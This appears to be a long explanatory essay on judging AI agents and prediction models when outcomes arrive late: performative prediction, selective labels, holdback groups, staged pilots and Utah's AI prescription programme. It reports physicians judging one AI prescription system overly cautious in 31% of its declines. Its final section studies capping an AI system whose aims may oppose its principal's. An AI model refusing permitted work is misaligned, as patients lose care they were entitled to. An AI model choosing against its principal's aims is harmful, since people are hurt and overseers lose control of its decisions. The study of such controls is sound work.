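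The score may never settle if doctors react more sharply. If they give full treatment to anyone above 30% and none to anyone below, the score alternates between 50% and 10% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that the score oscillates like this whenever the response is steep enough. They also show that a score can perform worse after an update even when developers switch to a better method, so an organisation could reject a real improvement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdback group, whose outcomes the score can't affect.

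### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put these effects into a general framework. A model has settings θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution is fixed. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss (its penalty for error) on a case z, its *performative risk* is

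PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces. Retraining on that data then gives the same model.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data can shift for a given change in the settings, β is how strongly a shift in the data can change the direction in which training pushes the settings, and γ is how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the heart-risk example with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is ⅔, so each update removes a third of the remaining distance. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to settle.

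Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best one when performative effects are weak enough. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst available model. Their example is abstract, but the same mathematics fits a firm deciding how much to train a group of employees, from 0 (no training) to 1 (the full programme). Training at level θ costs θ²/2, and each unit of training returns 0.75θ, perhaps because people get more out of it when their colleagues are trained too.

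The firm starts with training at 0.8 and measures a return of 0.6 per unit. If that return were fixed, the best level would be 0.6, so the firm cuts training to 0.6. The return then drops to 0.45, and the firm cuts training to 0.45. Eventually it trains nobody, earns nothing, and sees no reason in its data to change. The full programme would have earned 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and any smaller amount of training would also have made a profit.

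To check whether a model is stable, a principal needs only the data that results from using it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether the model is the best is much harder, because each alternative has to be judged on the data that would result from using that alternative. If outcomes take two years to appear, trying each alternative takes another two years.

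Even the model with the lowest performative risk may not be the one a principal wants, because a model can lower this risk by making outcomes easier to predict as well as by forecasting them accurately. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with illustrative numbers added, an event would happen to 70% of a high-risk group if the model treated everyone alike, and a higher prediction makes the event more common. The stable model predicts 75%, which matches the rate that results. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its prediction is too high, but its risk is lower because it makes the outcome more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. If the event is losing a job, more people in the group lose their jobs under this model than under the stable one.

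The framework also compares models only with each other. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that it omits the case in which nobody deploys a model. A principal deciding whether to delegate needs to compare deploying a model with not deploying one.

### Hiring, lending and research

In hiring, a performative effect could make an agent with no skill look skilled. Suppose an agent scores 200 new employees at random, and managers give the top 100 a good training programme. If 70% of the trained employees succeed and 50% of the others do, the scores will have an AUROC of 0.60, which suggests modest skill. A vendor could report this track record honestly. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism requires only that managers act on the scores.

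The standard lending example is also hypothetical. A bank predicts that an applicant may default, charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and so makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations with real credit records, but they had to assume how applicants would react. They modelled applicants who adjust their finances to get a better score, rather than the burden of higher interest. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that predicting default separately for each interest rate might solve the interest-rate problem, but that applicants who change their behaviour to suit the model are harder to deal with.

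The same thing could hypothetically happen with research funding. If an agent rates a direction as unpromising, the laboratory may give it one person for six months instead of five people for three years. That person finds little, and the agent appears to have been right. Similarly, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study cut their own work short when they gave up on ambitious ideas too soon.

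The best evidence of possible self-fulfilling predictions comes from doctors' judgements about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors expect a very poor recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* argues that if such a prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts believed that 913 of these (64%) had had some chance of recovery. This is also opinion, and the chance may have been small, so the study does not show how many would have lived. It does suggest that the predictions of a model trained on such records would partly reflect doctors' pessimism rather than patients' biology.

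Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a model could then make this worse. A hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them get the machine, and they die. After retraining, it estimates their chance at 0%. If the machines improve in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now survive.

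One remedy is to ask for a separate prediction for each course of action, such as an employee's chance of success with training and without it. A manager could then see who would gain most from training, which a single score does not show. Ideally, the developer builds such a model with data from randomised trials. A developer who uses ordinary records instead has to assume that they capture everything that influenced both who got the training and who succeeded.

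### Testing for the effect by assigning predictions at random

Before deploying an agent, a principal can also test whether predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) describes a method that gives each case a positive or negative prediction at random, lets people act on it, and compares how often the event happens in the two groups. Because the predictions are random, any gap beyond chance must come from them. Comparing an agent's real high and low scorers wouldn't work, because they also differ in other ways.

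If the event happens at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For the employees who succeed 70% of the time with training and 50% without it, N is 46. At that size, the average result only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 94 employees per group. Smaller effects need many more cases. If training raised the success rate only to 55%, the formula would give about 770 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to find with the cases available.

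Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the method detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. An item's position isn't really a prediction, but they knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of effect.

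The method assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If a low score discourages half of the employees and motivates the other half, the average outcome may not change and the test will miss the effect. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a performative effect, though a positive one is good evidence of it. The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and it requires someone willing to act on random predictions. A firm might accept that for a training programme, but a hospital could not give doctors random prognoses for patients in a coma.

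Gower-Winter and Krempl did not design the test for late outcomes. A firm that hires four people a week would need 47 weeks to recruit two groups of 94, then two more years to learn everyone's outcome. It could analyse the early results, but those come mostly from people who have left. If training mainly helps people who stay, the early results could show no effect even though the scores are already affecting the firm's record of who succeeds.

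## Holdback groups and missing outcomes

A firm's record of who succeeds also leaves out everybody it never hired. Banks have the same problem, called selective labels, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid their loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for their hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients.

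Missing outcomes can make an agent look accurate while it passes over better candidates. In this invented example, a firm has 100 vacancies and 200 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Agent's forecast of success | Hired | Successes the firm sees | Successes if it had hired them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long experience in the industry | 50 | 80% | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Short experience in the industry | 50 | 60% | 50 | 30 | 30 |
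| From another industry | 100 | 40% | 0 | None | 80 |

Every forecast the firm can check is right, but the firm would have had 80 successes instead of 70 if it had given the second 50 jobs to people from another industry. Retraining the agent on its own results can't correct the 40% forecast, because those results include nobody from that group.

### What other people's decisions reveal

Some of the missing outcomes may be in the records of people who decided differently. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, where some judges release many more defendants than others.

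Imagine two judges who each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. An algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten missed their hearing, detaining them would have left 80 people released and 11 missed hearings, three fewer than the strict judge had. The comparison is fair because the release rates are equal and every outcome in it is known. (In practice, it takes many judges and defendants to average out luck.)

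This method can only test the effect of making a lenient decision-maker stricter. It provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' largest estimate, that an algorithm could cut crime by 24.7% with no more people in jail, also relied on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. If all of a firm's recruiters reject people from other industries, comparing recruiters would not show how those people would have performed.

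Another approach is to use the applicants a firm hired to represent similar ones it rejected. If recruiters hired one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each one hired counts 20 times. This works only if the recruiters knew nothing relevant that is missing from the records. When decision-makers knew more, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can in general give only a range for an algorithm's performance, and that range can be very wide. If an agent would have chosen 100 applicants, and the firm hired 60 of them and saw 48 succeed, the number of successes among the agent's choices could be anywhere from 48 to 88, depending on how the other 40 would have done.

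Experts can also guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores a model against the outcome where that is certain and against the experts' guesses elsewhere. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible because a model could do well against the guesses just by sharing the experts' mistakes.

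### Hiring people the agent would refuse

A firm can also obtain the missing outcomes by accepting some cases that the agent would refuse, which is called *exploration*. In the invented example, the firm could randomly pick ten of the 100 applicants from another industry and hire them instead of ten people with short experience. If the agent's forecasts were right, the firm would have two fewer successes on average. If eight of the ten succeed, the firm has good reason to doubt the 40% forecast, because if it were right, at least eight would succeed only about 1% of the time.

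In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested a more selective form of exploration on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large US company between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviewees took a job there.

The study compared the recruiters with two algorithms that chose whom to interview. Both began with the results of 2,617 interviews from before 2018 and predicted each later applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer. The first algorithm, an ordinary supervised learning model, picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The second, an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, added a bonus for being unusual:

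score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x lists the applicant's traits, x̄ lists the average applicant's traits, and V measures how much each trait varied among the people in the training data. The bonus, B, is large for an applicant whose traits were rare in those data. If applicants differed in only one rare trait, B would be about 1/√k, where k is the number of past interviewees with that trait, so it would halve each time k quadrupled. After every 100 applicants, each algorithm learned from the results of the interviews it had chosen.

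| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen applicants who would take a job | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Share of chosen applicants who are Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because recruiters had never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues made the estimates by counting similar interviewees several times, as described above. This method is more plausible here than in most settings, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the data lacked. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to get a job than lenient recruiters' picks. If recruiters had been using valuable hidden information, the strict recruiters' picks should have done better.

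Both algorithms probably beat the recruiters, but the results don't show that exploration helped. The UCB algorithm did slightly worse than the one that never explored, and neither visibly improved during the 16 months. One reason is that the algorithms could learn only from interviews that had actually taken place. If the UCB algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five, it got five results. The evidence that exploration speeds up learning comes from simulations. In one where Black applicants' chances of success rose steadily during 2018, the UCB algorithm detected the change much sooner than the other algorithm, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data on them.

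The algorithms also used race and gender directly, which may be illegal. Without that information, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the UCB algorithm's selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

"Quality" in this study means taking a job at the company, which a firm learns soon after the interview. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. With a two-year wait for performance ratings, a UCB algorithm that updated its bonuses only when outcomes came in would keep favouring the same unfamiliar kind of applicant, and the firm might hire hundreds before learning whether the first few were any good. Because the bonus depends only on applicants' traits, the firm can prevent this fairly easily by counting people as soon as it hires them, so that the bonus shrinks long before their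 results arrive.

### Deciding some cases without the agent

Exploration shows how refused applicants would have done, but not whether the firm is better off with the agent than without it. To find that out, the firm needs a holdback group, a random share of cases that its staff decide without seeing the agent's advice. The firm still needs exploration, because if recruiters, like the agent, reject everyone from other industries, the holdback group won't show how those applicants would have done.

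The firm in the earlier example had to assume that its staff would still make errors on 10% of decisions. With a holdback group, it can measure their error rate under the same conditions as the agent's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent's rate is 14% and not 10%, it needs about 1,030 decisions in each group. If it holds back only one case in ten, it needs about 510 decisions by staff and 4,600 by the agent. Staff then decide half as many cases, but at 200 decisions a week the full sample takes 25 weeks to collect instead of ten, not counting the feedback lag.

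Holdback groups also provide outcomes that the agent's predictions haven't affected, for use in retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large the group should be for this. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdback group, because doctors probably had a reason not to treat them, such as a low score.

### How many people to hold back

If the group is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. For N people, of whom n are in the holdback group, the total cost is

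cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. "Cost" can mean anything the organisation wants to reduce, such as deaths or bad loans.

Take 10,000 patients, 10% of whom would have an emergency without a score. A perfect score would reduce that to 6%, and a score trained on n patients reduces it to 6% plus 1/n. The expected number of emergencies is then:

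| Patients held back | Emergencies in the holdback group | Emergencies among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 693 | 703 |
| 250 | 25 | 624 | 649 |
| 500 | 50 | 589 | 639 |
| 750 | 75 | 567 | 642 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 453 | 703 |

The best holdback size is 500 people. Holding back 250 fewer leads to ten extra emergencies, while holding back 250 more leads to only about three, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. In this example the best size grows with the square root of N. With a million patients it would be 5,000, so the share held back falls from 5% to 0.5%.

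The holdback group has a single best size if four conditions hold. The loss for people without a score must not depend on how many there are. More training data must improve the score, each addition must help less than the last, and a score trained on enough people must be better than none.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove how the cost grows when a score is updated repeatedly. For this result, N is the number of people per year, and cost means the harm beyond what would happen if the score always matched people's true risk. The harm has three sources: some people have no score, the score is imprecise because it was trained on few people, and it goes out of date between updates. If an organisation holds back about N^(1/3) people for each update and makes about N^(1/3) updates a year, all three grow at the same rate:

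harm from having no score: N^(1/3) people × N^(1/3) updates = N^(2/3)

harm from imprecision: N people × 1/N^(1/3) = N^(2/3)

harm from an outdated score: N people × 1/N^(1/3) = N^(2/3)

With 1,000 times as many people, the total harm is then about 100 times as large. If the organisation never updates the score, or retrains it on outcomes that the score has already changed, the harm grows at least in proportion to N, so it is at least about 1,000 times as large.

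The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that harm is proportional to that error. It also assumes that the organisation can train on a case as soon as it appears, which is a serious limitation when outcomes arrive late. With a two-year lag, even a score updated every month reflects the risks of two years ago, so the harm from an outdated score can still grow in proportion to N. A holdback group would remove the bias from retraining but wouldn't shorten the lag.

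Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own. The example assumes an update every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, so N is 400,000. One method of calculation gives a holdback group of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. Another, based on weaker assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164.

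These figures are illustrative, not medical advice, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the score's original data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves. Their estimates imply that the 10,271 women would have very roughly 15 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if doctors had used the updated score for them.

### What happens to a holdback group over time

Members of a holdback group miss out on a good agent, or are protected from a bad one, for as long as the group lasts. Managers who believe the agent is good are therefore likely to want to end the holdback early. Alibaba randomly gave 302 customer service workers an AI agent to supervise in August 2024, while 345 others worked without one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the experiment lasted 17 days and that everyone got the agent the day after it ended. Any effect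 that takes a year to appear, such as workers losing skills, would by then have had time to affect both groups.

Ending a holdback does less damage when each case involves a single decision. If a firm randomly assigns vacancies to an agent or to its recruiters for three months, it can still compare the employees each hired two years later, even if the agent has made every hiring decision since.

The agent may also change during the test. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced three models with one in phases and ran a randomised experiment in each. The experiments had different comparison groups, users and lengths, so *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) does not multiply the gains to estimate the total improvement. Keeping a small group on the three original models throughout would have allowed a direct comparison, but that group would have had an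 outdated product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites a proposal to let medical AI systems change during a trial, with the trial's rules governing each update. Late outcomes would still reflect old versions of the system, as they do in an investment agent's track record.

Finally, the groups can influence each other. Doctors who treat both groups may learn what kind of patient the score flags and use that knowledge with patients who have no score, which makes the score look less useful than it is. An organisation can reduce this by giving each group its own staff. On a social platform, a new feature may work only if both people in a conversation have it. If the platform holds back 10% of users at random, everyone else can use the feature with only about 90% of their contacts. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows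 how to correct for this. In a very small experiment, a measured gain of 1.8 points would correspond to 1.8/0.9 = 2 points if everyone had the feature.

### Is it fair to the people held back?

One objection to holdback groups is that a doctor who has a useful score should use it for every patient. In the pre-eclampsia example, some women would become ill because the health service withheld a score it could have calculated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdback group confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, whereas every alternative they consider spreads inaccuracy over the whole population. They accept that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, the method is ruled out and everyone has to rely on a worse method.

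That reply is convincing about the total harm but not about who bears it. The women held back before an update get nothing from it, because only later patients benefit. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that the usual defence of randomised trials, that experts don't know which option is better, no longer applies once a score has proved its worth. They compare three ways of choosing the group:

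| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | The group represents everyone | Patients don't consent |
| Random hospitals or areas | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the places may be unrepresentative |
| Volunteers | Patients consent | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated score may be less accurate |

Whether a holdback is acceptable also depends on what the score is for. Chislett and colleagues contrast a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes with a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission within a year. Family doctors treat the Scottish score as one consideration among many, so going without it probably does little harm. A patient with sepsis may die if treatment is delayed, and may be too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues say that holding back the sepsis model would be a "gross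 violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

For most new AI agents, the objection is weakest on the first day, because nobody knows yet whether the agent decides better than the staff. People in the holdback group may be better off. An organisation that starts with a holdback group and shrinks it as favourable results come in has a better case than one that gives everyone the agent and later withdraws it from a few. It can also introduce the agent at its sites in random order over time, as health services in Wales did with a score for emergency admissions, so that everyone gets it eventually. When outcomes arrive late, the last sites have to wait longer than the feedback lag, or there will be nothing to compare.

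### Decisions that happen only once

A holdback group needs many similar cases. A company deciding on one merger or one software architecture can't put part of that decision in a comparison group. A company that decides on four supplier contracts a year would need more than 500 years to make 1,030 decisions in each group.

A vendor whose agent advises 300 companies on mergers would, in principle, have enough decisions for a comparison. But the advice would have to go to a random subset of the companies, and few boards are likely to agree to that. Even then, the result would be an average over 300 mergers, so a board could learn from it whether the agent's advice tends to help, but not whether its own merger was a good idea.

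## Staged commitments and reversible choices

A board can't test a merger against a comparison group, but it can often commit in stages, for example by first running one joint project with the other company. A principal can delegate to an agent in the same way, giving it a little authority, checking the results and then giving it more. When feedback takes two years, however, each step produces plenty of evidence within weeks, but very little of it shows whether the decisions were good.

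### From silent running to wider authority

The usual sequence has five stages. In the first, called *silent running* or shadow mode, the agent makes its own decision on every case, but staff decide as before and nobody acts on the agent's decisions. In the second, the agent gives advice. In the third, it acts, but only after a person has approved each action. In the fourth, it acts alone within a cap on the number, size or type of decisions. In the fifth, the principal loosens or removes the cap.

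| Stage | What the principal learns within weeks | What it can't learn until outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How often the agent agrees with staff, breaks a rule or contradicts itself | Who was right when they disagreed |
| Advice | How often staff follow the advice, and whether it saves time | Whether staff decide better with it |
| Reviewed action | How often reviewers overrule the agent, and why | Whether the reviewers were right to approve the rest |
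| Capped action | Complaints, costs, gross failures | The error rate of the agent's own decisions |
| Wider authority | Whether the agent copes with more cases and harder ones | Slow effects, such as applicants learning what it rewards |

During silent running, unlike in the later stages, the agent's forecasts can't affect what happens, so the eventual outcomes are a clean test of them. Selective labels are still a problem because the outcomes cover only the options that staff chose.

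Until the outcomes arrive, the principal mostly has agreement rates, which are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose staff get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and the agent agrees with them 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, either the agent or the staff must be right, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if it is right in all of them, to 15%, if the staff are. In the earlier example of a firm choosing whether to delegate, the good agent made errors on 11% of decisions and the bad one on 14%, so both could agree with the staff 95% of the time. Having experts study the disagreements would help, but this relies on expert judgement, which has the weaknesses already described.

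### What a pilot is worth

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A principal can acquire one by paying for a pilot, a small first step, and then using what it learns to decide whether to take the larger step.

The firm in that example gained $10 on each decision by a good agent, lost $20 on each by a bad one, and was equally likely to have either. With a 104-week lag, delegating all 200 decisions a week over a 156-week period had an expected value of −$52,000. If the firm instead delegates only 20 a week until the first outcomes arrive, a good agent earns $20,800 in the first 104 weeks and another $104,000 at full volume in the last 52. A bad one loses $41,600 before the firm stops using it. The expected value is now ($124,800 − $41,600)/2, or +$41,600.

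That assumes the pilot's first outcomes settle which agent the firm has. To be right 19 times in 20, it needs about 1,300 outcomes, and a smaller pilot takes longer to produce them:

| Pilot decisions per week | Value if the first outcomes settle the question | Weeks needed to collect 1,300 outcomes | Week in which the firm has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no pilot) | −$52,000 | 6.5 | 110.5 |
| 100 | $0 | 13 | 117 |
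| 40 | +$31,200 | 32.5 | 136.5 |
| 20 | +$41,600 | 65 | 169 |
| 10 | +$46,800 | 130 | 234 |

The two smallest pilots look best in the second column, but neither can finish within the 156 weeks. If the firm with 20 decisions a week loses patience after 20 weeks of outcomes, it will have 400 outcomes to judge the agent by and will misjudge it nearly one time in five. The whole plan is then worth about $2,000.

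A better design is to concentrate the pilot in a short period. The firm gives the agent every decision for six and a half weeks, which produces 1,300 cases, then hands the work back to its staff and waits for the outcomes. The pilot costs $6,500 on average. The firm has all the outcomes by week 110.5, and the remaining weeks bring the plan's value to about $32,000, even allowing for one wrong verdict in 20. Spreading the cases out wastes money because the outcomes of decisions made in week 90 aren't known until week 194, after the period has ended.

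One drawback of the short pilot is that all its cases come from one season. The firm also has to keep its staff for two years and keep access to the same version of the agent, which few vendors are likely to promise. The option is worth nothing if the firm can't act on what it learns, for example because it has already dismissed the staff.

### Authority that grows on a schedule

Staged plans most often go wrong when the steps are scheduled by date. Suppose the same firm starts with 20 decisions a week and doubles the number every 13 weeks, up to the full 200. At each increase, managers can point to high agreement, few complaints and a quarter without serious trouble. By week 104 the agent has made 14,300 decisions, and the firm hasn't seen any of their outcomes. If the agent is bad, those decisions have cost $286,000, compared with $41,600 for a pilot that stayed at 20 a week. The average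 value of the plan falls to −$19,500.

When outcomes arrive long after decisions, the first few quarters will show few failures whether the agent's decisions are good or bad. A principal can avoid expanding delegation on that basis by capping the number of decisions whose outcomes are still outstanding. That number is the weekly volume multiplied by the lag in weeks, so a cap of 2,080 allows 20 decisions a week with a 104-week lag, or 160 a week with a 13-week lag. At the cap, volume can rise only if outcomes start arriving sooner or the principal raises the cap, which it should do only on the basis of outcomes it has already seen.

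### Utah's AI prescription pilots

Utah has a public version of this sequence. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The system can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

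The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three stages of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

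The office later tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and moving to the next step still needs the office's approval. Under the old rule, if 200 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood pressure tablets, all other kinds of medicine could have advanced after only 50 renewals between them. Two drugs also came off the permitted list, including flecainide, which had increased deaths in the arrhythmia trial.

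Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results, from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the extra review could only raise agreement.

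Physicians considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and passed to them. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so may well be right, but if a company adjusts a system to match its physicians and then measures it by how often they agree with it, the score should rise whether or not patients do any better. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

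Physicians also disagree with each other, so in its *Regulatory Relief Process* the office expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI system alongside how often they disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with one another. By this measure the system has little room to improve, but its effect on patients is still unknown.

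The company can measure most of the agreement's benchmarks immediately: approvals, agreement with physicians, successful transmission, requests for a human, satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, and the plan includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures belong to later phases. The system therefore gains authority before the evidence on benefit is available. The safety evidence is also limited. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without serious harm would still be consistent with a serious harm rate of up to 1.2%, even if all harm came to light immediately.

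In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. To its credit, Utah did not advance the pilot just because time had passed, and seven months after the announcement it was still in its first phase. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension needed a separate decision.

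That month the state added three pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for mild acne. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), it starts with 100 patients and review beforehand, moves to 500 with daily review afterwards, and then to weekly checks of a sample.

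Before a pilot of this kind can end advance review, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and no case in which the system missed a rule requiring it to stop. A stage of 100 patients may not produce that many cases, and with only 100 cases, a measured rate of 95% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. Acne creams also tend to take two or three months to work, so if 100 patients signed up in a fortnight, the first stage could end before anyone's skin had improved.

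The rule for reducing the agent's authority is better. A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and it returns the system to full human review. This avoids the usually difficult step of getting people to agree that the agent should lose its authority.

### Medicines approved before the outcome is known

Drug regulators have decades of experience with that argument. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to some medicines for serious conditions on the strength of a proxy, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients really benefit. (US guidelines on hiring tests allow something similar, interim use while an employer completes a validity study.)

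Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated drug approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its original completion date. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for particular uses, granted between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, 29 had become regular approvals, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown better survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46. At least nine therefore became regular approvals without such evidence, often because the confirmatory trial had measured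 another proxy, such as how long the cancer took to grow.

These figures show how slowly the FDA withdraws approvals. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The programme may still do more good than harm, since patients with fatal diseases may have gained years of access to the drugs that worked.

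A law passed in late 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and makes it quicker to withdraw that approval. A principal can copy both ideas by setting up the holdback group and the collection of late outcomes before the agent starts work, and by making the agent's authority expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it based on the evidence.

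### Capping an agent whose aims are unknown

A cap limits the harm from a merely incompetent agent, but an agent with the wrong aims could misuse even a small allowance. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how to limit an AI system whose objective may be either the same as its principal's or the exact opposite. The principal can't check individual decisions, but it can fix the share of people in each group who get a treatment, which is easy to audit, and restrict the information the AI system uses to choose them.

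In their model, treating someone who benefits is worth +1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. If 400 of 900 patients would benefit, a principal without an AI system should treat nobody, because treating everyone would score 400 − 500 = −100. Suppose an AI system has full information and must treat exactly 400 patients. If it shares the principal's aims, it picks the 400 who would benefit and scores +400. If it has the opposite aims, it picks 400 of the 500 who wouldn't benefit and scores −400.

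A cautious principal might give the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. Its overall value for delegating is then

5/8 × (−400) + 3/8 × 400 = −100

and no other treatment rate makes it positive while the AI system has full information. Any freedom that helps a friendly system choose well helps a hostile one choose badly to the same degree.

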